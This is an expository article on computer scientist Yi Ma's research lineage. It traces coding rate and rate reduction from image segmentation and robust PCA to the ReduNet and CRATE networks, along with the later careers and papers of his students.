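# Yi Ma's students and collaborators, and how their ideas spread

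## Yi Ma's early groups and the idea of coding rate

Yi Ma is a computer scientist who works on computer vision and the mathematics of high-dimensional data. He studied automation and applied mathematics at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2000, and has since led research groups at five institutions. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Brief Biography of Professor Yi Ma*, he was at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign from 2000 to 2011; at Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), the company's Beijing laboratory, from January 2009 to January 2014; at ShanghaiTech University from February 2014 to November 2017; at Berkeley from January 2018; and at the University of Hong Kong from January 2023, where he now directs the School of Computing and Data Science. He left the regular Berkeley faculty in 2023 but stayed on as a visiting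 professor, according to the notice for his 2025 Columbia University seminar, *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence*.

In recent years Ma has also argued publicly that researchers should deduce AI systems from stated principles, and that today they mostly find them by chance. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook that Ma co-wrote, call current practice "largely inductive and trial-and-error" and blame poor understanding of powerful models for growing hype and fear. They describe their own deductive approach as both a contrast and a complement to that practice. Ma was blunter in an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, *The Mathematical Foundations of Intelligence* (2025). He said that many groups try designs without a principle and the lucky ones survive and spread, much as in mutation and natural selection,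 and that both processes waste a similar amount of effort. A good theory would make a few assumptions and derive the rest. The abstract of a 2026 conference talk by Ma, *Pursuing the Nature of Intelligence*, starts from the assumption that data have low-dimensional structure and that learning means finding it.

### Measuring low-dimensional structure

A gray photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, or one point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static. Photographs of a single face under changing light fill a tiny part of it, because only the light varies. They lie close to a subspace (a flat set through the origin, such as a line or a plane) with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Data have low-dimensional structure when they contain many measured values but vary in only a few independent ways.

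To search for such structure, a program needs a way to compare candidate descriptions, and Ma was stuck on this problem for years. Lines and planes both have zero volume in a higher-dimensional space, and their differential entropy, the usual measure of spread for continuous data, is minus infinity. In the interview, Ma gave the example of eight dots on a line. One can describe them as separate points, as clusters, as samples from a line or as samples from a plane, and volume cannot be used to rank these descriptions.

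He solved this problem with lossy coding, a branch of Claude Shannon's information theory that deals with storing data to within a permitted error. Treating each dot as a small ball whose radius is the permitted error makes the size of every description finite.

The coding rate puts a number on that size. Suppose a system represents each sample by a feature vector, a list of d numbers, and let the n vectors for n samples form the columns of a matrix Z. Then

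R(Z) = ½ log det(I + d/(nε²) ZZᵀ)

The product ZZᵀ, divided by n, is a d-by-d table of how far the features spread in each direction. The allowed squared error for a whole vector is ε², or ε²/d for each entry, so the factor d/ε² expresses the spread in units of allowed error. The identity matrix I represents the error ball itself. The determinant combines the spreads in all directions into a squared volume, and the ½ in front of the logarithm amounts to taking its square root. This gives roughly the number of error balls that fit into the region the data occupy, and the logarithm converts that number into the length of the code that identifies one ball. The answer is in bits per sample with logarithms to base 2, or in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits, with natural logarithms. A direction in which the features do not vary contributes a factor of one, whose logarithm is zero, so it adds nothing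 to the code length. The result is an estimate that treats the data as an ellipsoidal cloud, and points along a curve could need fewer bits than it predicts.

Rate reduction compares the features as a whole with the same features sorted into groups. If group j holds nⱼ of the n samples, with features Zⱼ, then

ΔR = R(Z) − Σⱼ (nⱼ/n) R(Zⱼ)

The first term is large when the features together spread over many directions. The second is the average rate of the separate groups, weighted by their size. It is small when each group spreads over only a few directions of its own. Ma summarized this in the interview as "the volume of the whole minus the parts."

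Two classes with one unit vector each are enough to show how rate reduction works. Suppose d = 2 and ε² = 0.5. If the vectors are at right angles, ZZᵀ is the identity, the factor d/(nε²) is 2, and the determinant is 3 × 3 = 9, so the total rate is ½ ln 9 = 1.099 nats. Within one class n is 1, the factor rises to 4, and the determinant is 5, so each class has a rate of ½ ln 5 = 0.805 nats. Subtracting the average class rate from the total gives a reduction of 0.294 nats. If the two vectors coincide, the total rate is also ½ ln 5 and the reduction is zero. At an angle θ between these extremes, the reduction is ½ ln((9 − 4cos²θ)/5), which increases with the angle, from 0.168 nats at 45 degrees to 0.235 at 60. Lengthening the vectors would also raise the reduction, so only features of the same length can be compared fairly.

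The permitted error ε is still hard to choose. When asked in the interview how to set it, Ma said the question had taken him almost thirty years to understand. He now sees two roles for noise. It spreads out from the data into the surrounding space, so removing it leads back to the data. It also joins isolated samples into a continuous surface, as raindrops on a pavement stay separate until they are dense enough to wet all of it. He added that his group was still working out how the two roles fit together.

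### Sorting data by the length of their code

Ma worked with the coding rate long before he applied it to neural networks. It comes from his years at Illinois and a problem called segmentation, which is to sort samples from several sources by source without being told which came from where. The standard approach fits a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The fit breaks down when the data are nearly flat, because the density of a Gaussian grows without bound as it flattens onto a plane.

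In *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006) proposed another criterion, which is to choose the grouping that gives the shortest total code at a given error. The total includes the code for the samples within each group and the code for the labels that record each sample's group. A simple search starts with every sample in its own group, repeatedly merges the two groups whose union shortens the total most, and stops when no merger helps. Harm Derksen is a mathematician who was then at the University of Michigan, and the other two co-authors, Wei Hong and John Wright, were Ma's students. The paper appeared in a journal in September 2007.

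The two perpendicular vectors from the example above show how this determines the number of groups. If each vector occurs a hundred times, which leaves the rates unchanged, and we ignore the small overhead of describing each group, coding all the samples together takes 1.585 bits per sample. Coding the two groups separately takes 1.161 bits plus one for the label, or 2.161 in all, so a single group gives the shorter code. When ε is ten times smaller, coding the samples together takes 7.651 bits each, while coding them separately takes 4.324 plus one, or 5.324, so two groups give the shorter code. The number of groups therefore doesn't have to be chosen in advance, but ε does, and the result depends on it. A choice of ε is often easier to justify than a choice of the number of groups.

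The 2007 paper's contribution was mainly theoretical. In *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Coding and Compression*, the journal version, Ma, Hong and Wright wrote that analyzing the coding length ties segmentation to rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that relates code length to error. The students then applied the method to images. In *Unsupervised Segmentation of Natural Images via Lossy Data Compression*, Allen Yang, Wright, Ma and the Berkeley engineer Shankar Sastry divided photographs into regions by treating patches of texture as the mixed data. They argued that near-flat distributions matter especially in images, because every texture is described with the same set of features and any one texture leaves some of them unused. Hossein Mobahi, Shankar Rao and Yang later also counted the bits needed to code the boundaries between regions, work that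 won them and Ma a best student paper award at the 2009 Asian Conference on Computer Vision.

In 2009, Wright, Ma and three colleagues also turned the criterion into a classifier, which assigns a new sample to the class whose code it lengthens least. The University of Hong Kong's *Publications of Professor Yi Ma* groups these papers with the later work on neural networks and labels the 2007 paper as the original.

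### Recognizing faces through corruption

The second strand of the Illinois work dealt with damaged images. A scarf or a pair of sunglasses completely changes some pixels in an image of a face and leaves the rest unchanged, and methods that assume small errors everywhere work poorly on such images. Wright, Yang, Arvind Ganesh, Sastry and Ma addressed this problem in *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, published in February 2009.

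Their method uses the flatness described above. If the images of one person under different lighting lie near a subspace, a new image of that person is approximately a weighted sum of the stored ones. The program pools everyone's stored images and looks for weights that reproduce the new image. With enough stored images there are infinitely many solutions, so the program takes the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm). That solution tends to be sparse, meaning that most weights are exactly zero. The program then checks whose images alone reproduce the new image best.

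A small example shows why the absolute values matter. Each image is reduced to two numbers, and three people have one stored image each: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The new image is (0.6, 0.8), which matches the third person's. Minimizing the sum of squared weights gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so all three people get some weight. Minimizing the sum of absolute weights gives 0, 0 and 1, because those weights total 1 and the others total 1.2.

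To account for corruption, the program adds a second set of unknowns, one error for each pixel, and includes their absolute values in the same sum. It can then treat a scarf as a limited number of large errors and match the rest of the face, without anyone marking the unreliable pixels in advance.

The group's later papers show that the idea needed a lot more work before it could be used outside the laboratory. In *Towards a Practical Face Recognition System* (2012), Andrew Wagner, Wright, Ganesh, Zihan Zhou, Mobahi and Ma worked on faces that are out of alignment with the stored images. Yang, Zhou, Ganesh, Sastry and Ma published faster algorithms for the minimization in 2013. There was also some argument over the theory, and in November 2011 five of the group posted a tutorial on sparsity and robustness in face recognition to clear up what they saw as confusions in the literature.

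### Robust principal component analysis

In the face problem, the subspace comes from stored, clean images. In other problems, clean data are often unavailable, and the program has to find the subspace from damaged data. Principal component analysis (PCA), the classical way to find a subspace, picks the low-rank matrix closest to the data in squared error. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its columns span. PCA works well against small random noise, but a single wildly wrong entry can shift its answer a long way, because squaring makes a large error dominate the sum.

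*Robust Principal Component Analysis*, a preprint of May 2009, studied exact recovery of a corrupted low-rank matrix. Its acknowledgments thank the mathematician Emmanuel Candès for discussions, and by December he was a co-author of the fuller treatment, *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009). That paper, by Candès and Xiaodong Li of Stanford with Ma and Wright, took a data matrix M to be the sum of a low-rank part L and a sparse part S, and examined when both can be recovered. By December 2009 Wright was at MSRA, and Ma was working at both MSRA and Illinois. The paper appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in May 2011.

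Their procedure, Principal Component Pursuit, chooses L and S to add up to M while keeping the following cost as small as possible:

‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁

The first term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of L, which measure its extent in each independent direction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, weighted by λ. Directly minimizing the rank of L and the number of non-zero entries in S is intractable in general. These two substitutes make the problem convex, so any local minimum is global and standard algorithms can find it.

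Suppose every entry of a 100-by-100 matrix should be 1, but one entry is 11. The theory sets λ at 1/√n for an n-by-n matrix, which is 0.1 here, so λ needs no tuning. The correct split puts the matrix of ones in L, for a penalty of 100, and the error of 10 in S, for a penalty of 1, which makes 101 in total. Leaving the error in L gives a total of 110, and moving the whole matrix into S gives 1,001. The correct split has the lowest total penalty of all possible splits.

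Candès and colleagues proved that, under suitable assumptions, the procedure recovers both parts exactly, even when a fixed positive fraction of the entries are wrong by arbitrary amounts. The assumptions are needed to rule out ambiguous cases. For example, a matrix with a single non-zero entry is both low-rank and sparse, so no procedure could decide which part it belongs to. The low-rank part therefore has to be spread out, and the errors must not cluster in a few rows or columns.

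Real measurements also carry small noise in every entry, which the first theorem did not cover. In *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010) relaxed the requirement that L and S add up exactly to the data, and proved that the error in the recovered low-rank part is at most proportional to the noise. This theorem matters more in practice than the first, because a method that works only on otherwise perfect data would be of little use with a camera. Zhou was Ma's student at Illinois at the time.

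Surveillance video is the obvious application because a fixed background is nearly the same in every frame and goes into the low-rank part, while passers-by go into the sparse part. At MSRA, Ma's interns extended the approach to skewed or misaligned images. Yigang Peng, an intern from Tsinghua, worked with Ganesh and Wright on aligning sets of related images. Zhengdong Zhang and Xiao Liang worked with Ganesh on regular textures, such as the windows of a building, photographed at an angle. In both cases the program searches for the geometric correction that makes the low-rank part as simple as possible.

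This strand had stronger guarantees than the 2007 paper but a narrower subject. It gives conditions under which a program can recover a linear structure exactly. Coding length comes with no such guarantee, but it can be used to compare groupings of any data at a chosen precision. Ma returned to this older idea at Berkeley when he began working on neural networks.

### Where the students went

The table follows the University of Hong Kong's *Professor Yi Ma's Group*. Its entries for later positions are undated and some may be old, so they show where each person went but not necessarily where they work now.

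| Student | Illinois PhD | Thesis subject | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kun Huang | 2004 | Geometry of multiple visual sensors | Professor of medicine and assistant dean for data science, Indiana University |
| Allen Yang | 2006 | Estimating arrangements of subspaces | Director of a virtual reality center, Berkeley |
| Wei Hong | 2006 | Hybrid models of images | Google |
| John Wright | 2009 | Error correction by convex optimization | Associate professor of electrical engineering, Columbia |
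| Shankar Rao | 2009 | Robust clustering of image data | HRL Laboratories, California |
| Arvind Ganesh | 2012 | Low-rank matrix recovery in vision | Founder of Baazor.com, which Google bought in 2014 |
| Hossein Mobahi | 2012 | Optimization by Gaussian smoothing | Google |
| Zihan Zhou | 2012 | 3D reconstruction of urban scenes | Assistant professor, Pennsylvania State University |
| Kerui Min | No thesis listed | None listed | Chief executive of MetaSOTA |

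Min came to MSRA as an intern from Fudan University in 2009. He helped extend Principal Component Pursuit to incomplete measurements in a 2013 paper with Wright, Ganesh and Ma. He went into business and was for a time chief scientist of Cheetah Mobile, where Ma sits on the board. He has since returned to the group's work, translating the 2026 textbook into Chinese.

Of the nine, Wright did most to develop the theory further. Wright wrote a master's thesis on segmentation by lossy compression in 2006 and co-wrote all three of the main papers described here. In 2022 Wright and Ma published *High-Dimensional Data Analysis with Low-Dimensional Models* with Cambridge University Press, a textbook on sparse and low-rank methods that came out in Chinese two years later. Ma told Machine Learning Street Talk that the work behind the book had changed his view of optimization. In the worst case, searching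 for sparse or low-rank solutions looks hopeless because there are so many false minima, but when the structure comes from nature, the landscape is often regular enough for a simple downhill search to succeed. He said this partly explains why training a neural network works at all.

The same year, Wright co-authored the paper on the group's first network derived from rate reduction, and he hosted Ma's seminar at Columbia in May 2025. Sam Buchanan, Wright's doctoral student at Columbia, also went on to work with Ma.

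## The Berkeley and Hong Kong groups, and where their members went

At Berkeley, Ma shared several of his doctoral students with other professors. Yaodong Yu's second adviser was Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in statistics and machine learning. Haozhi Qi, who studies how robots can handle objects, also worked with the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik. Jiantao Jiao and Jason Lee advise Druv Pai along with Ma. Students with several advisers take on problems from different research areas, and much of what the group's members have published is unrelated to coding rate.

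Undergraduates and students at other universities did a good deal of the work. A 2021 paper on rate reduction has eleven authors, according to the CV of one of them, Shengbang (Peter) Tong, who was then a Berkeley undergraduate. The University of Hong Kong lists another, Xili Dai, as a co-supervised student at a Guangzhou university, and a third, Mingyang Li, as a graduate of the Tsinghua-Berkeley Shenzhen Institute. Ryan Chan joined the group before starting a doctorate elsewhere. The postdocs and visitors included Chong You and Benjamin Haeffele, who both had doctorates from Johns Hopkins University. Chong You went on to Google Research. Ma's doctoral students in Hong Kong are Tianzhe Chu and Feng Chen.

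Ma's years at ShanghaiTech are much harder to trace. His Hong Kong group's list includes no theses, postdocs or visitors from there, but it is out of date in places, so he may have trained people it omits. It does include two theses from the Shenzhen institute, by Chaobing Song on faster optimization algorithms (2020) and by Li on interpretable features (2022). Song went to Huawei and Li to Alibaba.

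### Yu, Buchanan and Pai

Yu studied mathematics at Nanjing University and earned a master's degree at the University of Virginia before coming to Berkeley. Yu was first author of the 2023 conference paper on CRATE, a network whose layers the group derived from a coding-rate objective. Yu finished in May 2024 with a thesis called *Reliable Representation Learning*. Even as a student, Yu spent much of the time on other subjects. One paper presented a vision model with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any single training example. Another, with Jordan and Ma, was about training one network across many separate devices.

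The Hong Kong list gives two later posts for Yu, at OpenAI and as an assistant professor at the University of Maryland. The university's page *Yaodong Yu* describes research on interpretable networks, robust and private models, and how machine learning systems fail. Interpretable networks are the closest of these to the group's method, but the description does not include compression.

Sam Buchanan finished a doctorate with Wright in 2022 and became a research assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, a graduate institute for computer science, where Buchanan worked on CRATE. In 2024, Buchanan gave tutorials on white-box transformers and helped organize the first Conference on Parsimony and Learning, which the University of Hong Kong hosted that January.

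Buchanan has since moved to Berkeley as a postdoc. Buchanan's stated subject in 2024 was the mathematics of representation learning, but on a later homepage it is efficiency in training large models. One example is *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), which Buchanan co-authored. It presents a method for long documents that restricts a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to a sliding window of recent text. The model keeps training as it reads, by predicting each next word, and so stores a compressed version of the earlier text in its weights. Compression is still central, but the network is a standard one, whereas the group's method would have derived its layers from an objective.

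Pai has stayed closest to that method. After a bachelor's and a master's degree at Berkeley, Pai began a doctorate there in autumn 2023. Four of the six recent works Pai highlights belong to the coding-rate line, including CRATE and the 2026 textbook. The other two are about existing systems. One examines when image generators start to memorize their training data, and the other explains an odd pattern in how language models distribute attention. Pai spent the summer of 2025 at Google Research and the autumn at Google DeepMind, and in mid-2026 was looking for a job in industry.

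### Tong and the blind spots of image models

Tong worked with Ma from June 2021 to May 2023 while taking three majors, and co-wrote papers that used rate reduction to build models that both recognize and generate images. In the last year of that period, Tong also worked with another Berkeley professor, Jacob Steinhardt, on automatically finding failures in multimodal systems (those that handle both text and images). The work with Steinhardt led to Tong's best-known paper.

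In August 2023 Tong started a doctorate at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Saining Xie. OpenAI funded Tong in 2024–2025 through its Superalignment Fellowship, a grant for graduate students working on AI safety, and Meta provided funding after that. The first major result was *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), which Tong wrote with LeCun, Xie, Ma, Ma's student Simon Zhai and one other researcher.

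They began with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Most open multimodal systems of the time used CLIP to turn an image into numbers that a language model could process. If CLIP gives two visibly different images nearly the same numbers, the language model has little information to distinguish them. To find such pairs, the researchers compared CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. They kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, out of a maximum of 1. From these they built MMVP, a set of 150 pairs with 300 simple questions, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

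A system scored only if it answered correctly for both images in a pair, so random guessing would earn 25 percent. Every system except OpenAI's GPT-4V and Google's Gemini scored lower. A system that can't tell the two images apart will give the same answer for both, such as "left," so it gets half the questions right but scores zero. People answered 95.7 percent of the individual questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would have gotten about 92 percent of pairs right, more than 50 points ahead of GPT-4V.

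The researchers then sorted the failures into nine patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested ten versions of CLIP and similar models on 15 pairs for each pattern. Larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, color and the state of an object. None of the ten got more than 4 of the 15 pairs right on orientation, or on text within images. Those failures are consistent enough to be convincing, but the smaller comparisons are unreliable. With higher-resolution images, the color score of OpenAI's version of CLIP fell from 8 pairs to 3, while its average hardly changed. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns against interpreting scores for single categories, because one pair is worth 6.67 points.

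The scores also don't measure how often systems misread ordinary photographs, because the pairs were chosen from images on which CLIP was already known to fail. They do link the errors to CLIP, since the scores of two open systems built on it correlated with CLIP's own at above 0.7 across the nine patterns. When the researchers also fed DINOv2's output into such a system, its vision improved. Blending the two models' outputs made the system worse at following instructions, but alternating them piece by piece avoided most of that decline.

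Tong went on to study what should replace CLIP. A 2025 paper found that models trained only on images improve with size and data until they match or overtake CLIP. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), Tong, Fan and colleagues trained models from scratch on mixtures of text, video and captioned images. Adding video slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, and vision needed far more data than language. The experiments in both papers are large and controlled, and none of them depends on rate reduction.

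Newer systems still showed the weakness that Tong found in 2024. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested visual skills that people develop before they can talk. In January 2026, the best model, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent against 94.1 for adults, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. The questions differ from those in MMVP, so the scores don't measure progress since then. Researchers still use MMVP, for instance in *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, from November 2026.

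### Chu and the two ways to finish a model

Chu was a co-author of the CRATE paper and is now a doctoral student in Hong Kong. Chu's most influential work is about post-training, the last stage in preparing a language model, for which developers mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tests which method teaches a rule that still works when the task changes. Tong, Xie and Ma were among the nine authors. The project extended a card game and a training setup from an earlier paper by Zhai, so by this time the group had a line of research on language models that was not based on coding rate.

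In the game, the model sees four cards and has to combine their values into 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. For example, with a queen, a 2 and two 3s, the training values allow 10 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 24. With the test values, the same pattern gives 30, so the model needs a different solution, such as 12 × 2 × 3 ÷ 3. The prompt states the rule each time, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

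The second task was to follow directions through real city streets. The researchers trained the model with compass directions and tested it with words such as "left" and "slightly right." They also changed the images, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, and gave both methods the same starting point and amount of computation. The table gives scores in percent on the changed tasks.

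| Changed task | Starting point | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Streets as text, new direction words | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Streets as images, new direction words | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

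In all six tests, RL improved the model's performance and SFT made it worse. But the gains on new card values were small, and even after RL the model failed in about 85 percent of those games. The result for new cities was much stronger, since the previous best on that benchmark was 44.0. The gains also depended on how often the model could check an answer and try again. The score on new values rose by 5.99 points with ten checks per game, but by only 0.48 with one.

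The contrast is sharper in the title than in the experiments. Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT. When Chu and colleagues left that step out, every RL run failed, because the model rambled and never gave an answer that the program could grade. Too much SFT was also a problem, because RL could not fix a model that had already overfit to the training rule.

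The paper appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2025 Paper* (2026) ranks it second. Replies have since narrowed its claim a good deal. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) studied the same card game and found a simpler explanation. In training, the cards changed with every hand but the rule for the queen never did, so the model learned to ignore the rule. Once the training prompts varied, SFT did far better on unseen rules. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the problem to the training data and proposes filtering it.

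*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (ICML 2026) goes further. RL lets a model make many attempts at each problem, so it usually learns from more material than SFT does. When the researchers gave SFT as many attempts to learn from, it generalized as well as RL, and with a carefully mixed dataset it did better. Chu's numbers still hold for the original setup, but they no longer support the general statement in the title of Chu's paper, because SFT seems to fail mainly when the examples are few or all alike.

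### Five other members

The next table combines the undated Hong Kong list with the June 2026 graduate showcase of Berkeley's AI research lab, BAIR (2026). It gives the university where each of the first three people began a doctorate, which some may have finished by now.

| Member | Role in the group | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Ryan Chan | Student researcher, Berkeley | Doctorate, University of Pennsylvania |
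| Christina Baek | Student researcher, Berkeley | Doctorate, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Zitong Yang | Student researcher, Berkeley | Doctorate, Stanford University |
| Simon Zhai | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Still on the list as a student |
| Haozhi Qi | Doctoral student, Berkeley | Research scientist, Amazon; faculty, University of Chicago |

### Whether members share Ma's doubts

Ma's complaint about trial and error and hype appears in the textbook he co-wrote with Buchanan and Pai, so they have put their names to it, but the wording may be more his than theirs. Their individual statements are milder, and neither complains of hype, though both clearly think the field needs more theory. Buchanan has asked which properties of data explain why deep learning succeeds or fails, and how to use the answer to design better networks. Pai wants to develop mathematical principles and use them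 to simplify and improve existing methods.

Tong has also criticized current AI in public, but on different grounds from Ma's. In the introduction to their 2026 paper, Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality" and compare language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who know objects only by their shadows. They add that good text is running out. They consider lossy compression a flaw of text, whereas Ma makes it the starting point for a theory of intelligence. As a remedy, Tong's group wants to train on far more video and images and to learn from controlled experiments what works, which is close to the inductive style that Ma objects to.

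Yu, Chu and the five researchers in the table above seem to have made no public statement on the question. Chu's paper criticizes one training method and recommends another. Yu studies how systems fail, which a researcher can do without objecting to the way the field works.

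## From rate reduction to white-box networks

Rate reduction began as a way to score a grouping of existing data. In 2020, Ma's team at Berkeley turned it into a training objective. During training, the groups stay fixed and the program changes the features to maximize the score.

### Maximal coding rate reduction

Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, called this objective maximal coding rate reduction, or MCR². They proposed it as an alternative to cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, which rewards a network only for predicting the right label. Networks trained with cross-entropy can fit even random labels, and they tend to squeeze each class toward a single direction. MCR² rewards features that are spread out overall but compact within each class. As before, all features must have the same length.

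According to the paper's main theorem, the best possible features place each class in its own subspace, at right angles to all the others, if the feature space is large enough to hold all the classes side by side. This is because the coding rate of a class depends on the shape of its cloud of points but not on its direction. Turning one class away from another therefore leaves the average rate of the classes unchanged but raises the rate of all the points together, until the two classes are perpendicular.

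Yu and colleagues also proved that each class fills all the dimensions available to it if the permitted error ε is small enough. For example, with two equal classes in a four-dimensional space and ε² = 0.5, spreading each class evenly over two dimensions instead of one raises the rate reduction from 0.511 to 0.588 nats. With ε² = 4, the same change lowers it from 0.059 to 0.041 nats, so a single direction per class is better when the permitted error is this large. Buchanan and colleagues still present the rate reduction principle in much the same form in their 2026 textbook.

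To test MCR², the group trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The benefit was clearest when they corrupted the training labels. With 10 percent of the labels corrupted, accuracy was 90.9 percent with cross-entropy and 91.2 percent with MCR². With half corrupted, accuracy fell to 60.4 percent with cross-entropy and 84.3 percent with MCR². Yu and colleagues listed the reason for this robustness as an open question. The objective was harder to use without labels. Clustering accuracy stalled at 57.0 percent, and the group had to rescale the objective's first term to reach 68.4 percent. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 62.3 percent.

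### ReduNet and the first "white box"

ResNet-18 was a product of trial and error, so only the objective had a theory behind it. Four months later, in October, Chan, Yu and colleagues (2020) showed in *Deep Networks from the Principle of Rate Reduction* that a procedure for maximizing rate reduction itself has the form of a network. They already called this network ReduNet, and the paper seems to be where the group first used the term "white box", since the June paper had only used "black box". Chan, Yu and colleagues (2021) combined the two papers in *ReduNet* and added new results.

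The procedure is gradient ascent. The program finds the small change to the features that raises the rate reduction fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Each step becomes one layer, which updates a feature vector z as follows:

z_new ∝ z + η(Ez − Σⱼ γⱼ πⱼ(z) Cⱼz)

Here η is the step size and γⱼ is the share of samples in class j. The matrix E pushes features toward directions in which the data have little spread so far. Cⱼ extracts the part of z that lies outside the subspace of class j, and subtracting that part moves z toward the subspace. Since the class of a new image is unknown, πⱼ(z) estimates the probability of each class from how closely z fits that class's subspace. The layer then rescales z to length one.

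In the two-vector example from the first section, suppose the vectors start 60 degrees apart, with one in each class, and η = 0.5. A single layer then widens the angle to 71 degrees and raises the rate reduction from 0.235 to 0.270 nats, where the maximum is 0.294.

At this point, "white-box" meant that the objective determined even the numbers in the network's matrices. Networks normally learn by back-propagation, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the errors at the output. ReduNet does not need back-propagation. At each layer, the program uses a formula to calculate the matrices E and Cⱼ from the training data, moves the features and goes on to the next layer. The resulting network also resembled existing designs. Like ResNet, it had a skip connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When the group required that shifting an image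 must not change its class, the matrices became convolutions, the standard operation in image networks.

On MNIST, an easy benchmark of handwritten digits, the calculated network reached 89.8 percent accuracy. The same design reached 93.2 percent when trained by back-propagation from a random start, and 97.8 percent when trained from the calculated matrices. The formula therefore gave a very good starting point, but the network still benefited from training.

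### One layer of CRATE

Calculating the matrices also requires matrix inverses, which take a lot of computation on large datasets. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, therefore derived only the form of each layer and used back-propagation to learn the values. This weakened the meaning of "white-box", because each matrix had a stated role but its values could not be calculated in advance. The paper still describes the network, CRATE, as "fully mathematically interpretable."

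CRATE represents an image as a set of tokens, one for each small square patch. Its objective is sparse rate reduction:

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

The first term is the coding rate of all the tokens. The second adds up their rates within a set of learned subspaces U₁ to U_K, which replace the labeled classes. The third penalizes the number of non-zero values. Each layer takes one step to compress the tokens and another to make them sparse.

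The compression step is meant to lower the second term. Its exact gradient contains a matrix inverse, which Yu and colleagues approximated by the start of a series. They then replaced the correlations between tokens with softmax weights, which are positive and add up to one. Apart from a constant, the step becomes

Z + Σₖ Uₖ(UₖᵀZ) softmax((UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ))

This is very close to attention, the operation in which a transformer updates each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. A standard transformer has several attention heads, each with separate matrices for comparing tokens and for averaging them. In CRATE, each subspace acts as a head and uses a single matrix, Uₖ, for both comparing and averaging.

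The sparsifying step uses another learned matrix, the dictionary D. Yu and colleagues assumed that D roughly preserves lengths and angles, so that rewriting the tokens in terms of D barely changes R(Z) and the program can ignore that term. One step of a standard sparse-coding algorithm called ISTA then gives

ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

where ReLU turns negative values into zeros. If D were the identity matrix, the default settings of 0.1 for η and λ would subtract 0.01 from every value and erase whatever fell below zero. The appendix concedes that the connection between this step and the full objective is heuristic.

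The derivation determines where Uₖ and D appear, and training sets their values. The formula uses Uₖ a final time to map the result back from the subspace to the full space, but the group's code uses an unrestricted learned matrix W there instead. The paper says this change was made for "implementation simplicity." But restoring the derived matrix cut accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 70.8 to 63.3 percent.

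### ImageNet results and CRATE-α

Yu and colleagues compared CRATE with the Vision Transformer (ViT), the standard transformer for images.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 5.72 | 71.5 |
| CRATE-Tiny | 6.09 | 66.7 |
| CRATE-Small | 13.12 | 69.2 |
| ViT-Small | 22.05 | 72.4 |
| CRATE-Base | 22.80 | 70.8 |
| CRATE-Large | 77.64 | 71.3 |

At about 22 million parameters, CRATE trailed ViT by only 1.6 points, which is close for a network with so few free choices. But CRATE-Tiny trailed ViT-Tiny by 4.8 points, and even CRATE-Large scored lower than ViT-Tiny, despite having more than thirteen times as many parameters. Scaling CRATE from Base to Large added just half a point.

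A team from Santa Cruz and Berkeley that included Ma, Yu and Pai took up this problem in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They traced it to the sparsifying step, whose small dictionary limited what the network could express. Their version, CRATE-α, has a dictionary four times as wide, a second dictionary for turning the sparse code back into tokens, and a skip connection around the step. With the same training, these changes added 5.3, 2.0 and 0.7 points respectively, raising accuracy from 68.5 to 76.5 percent.

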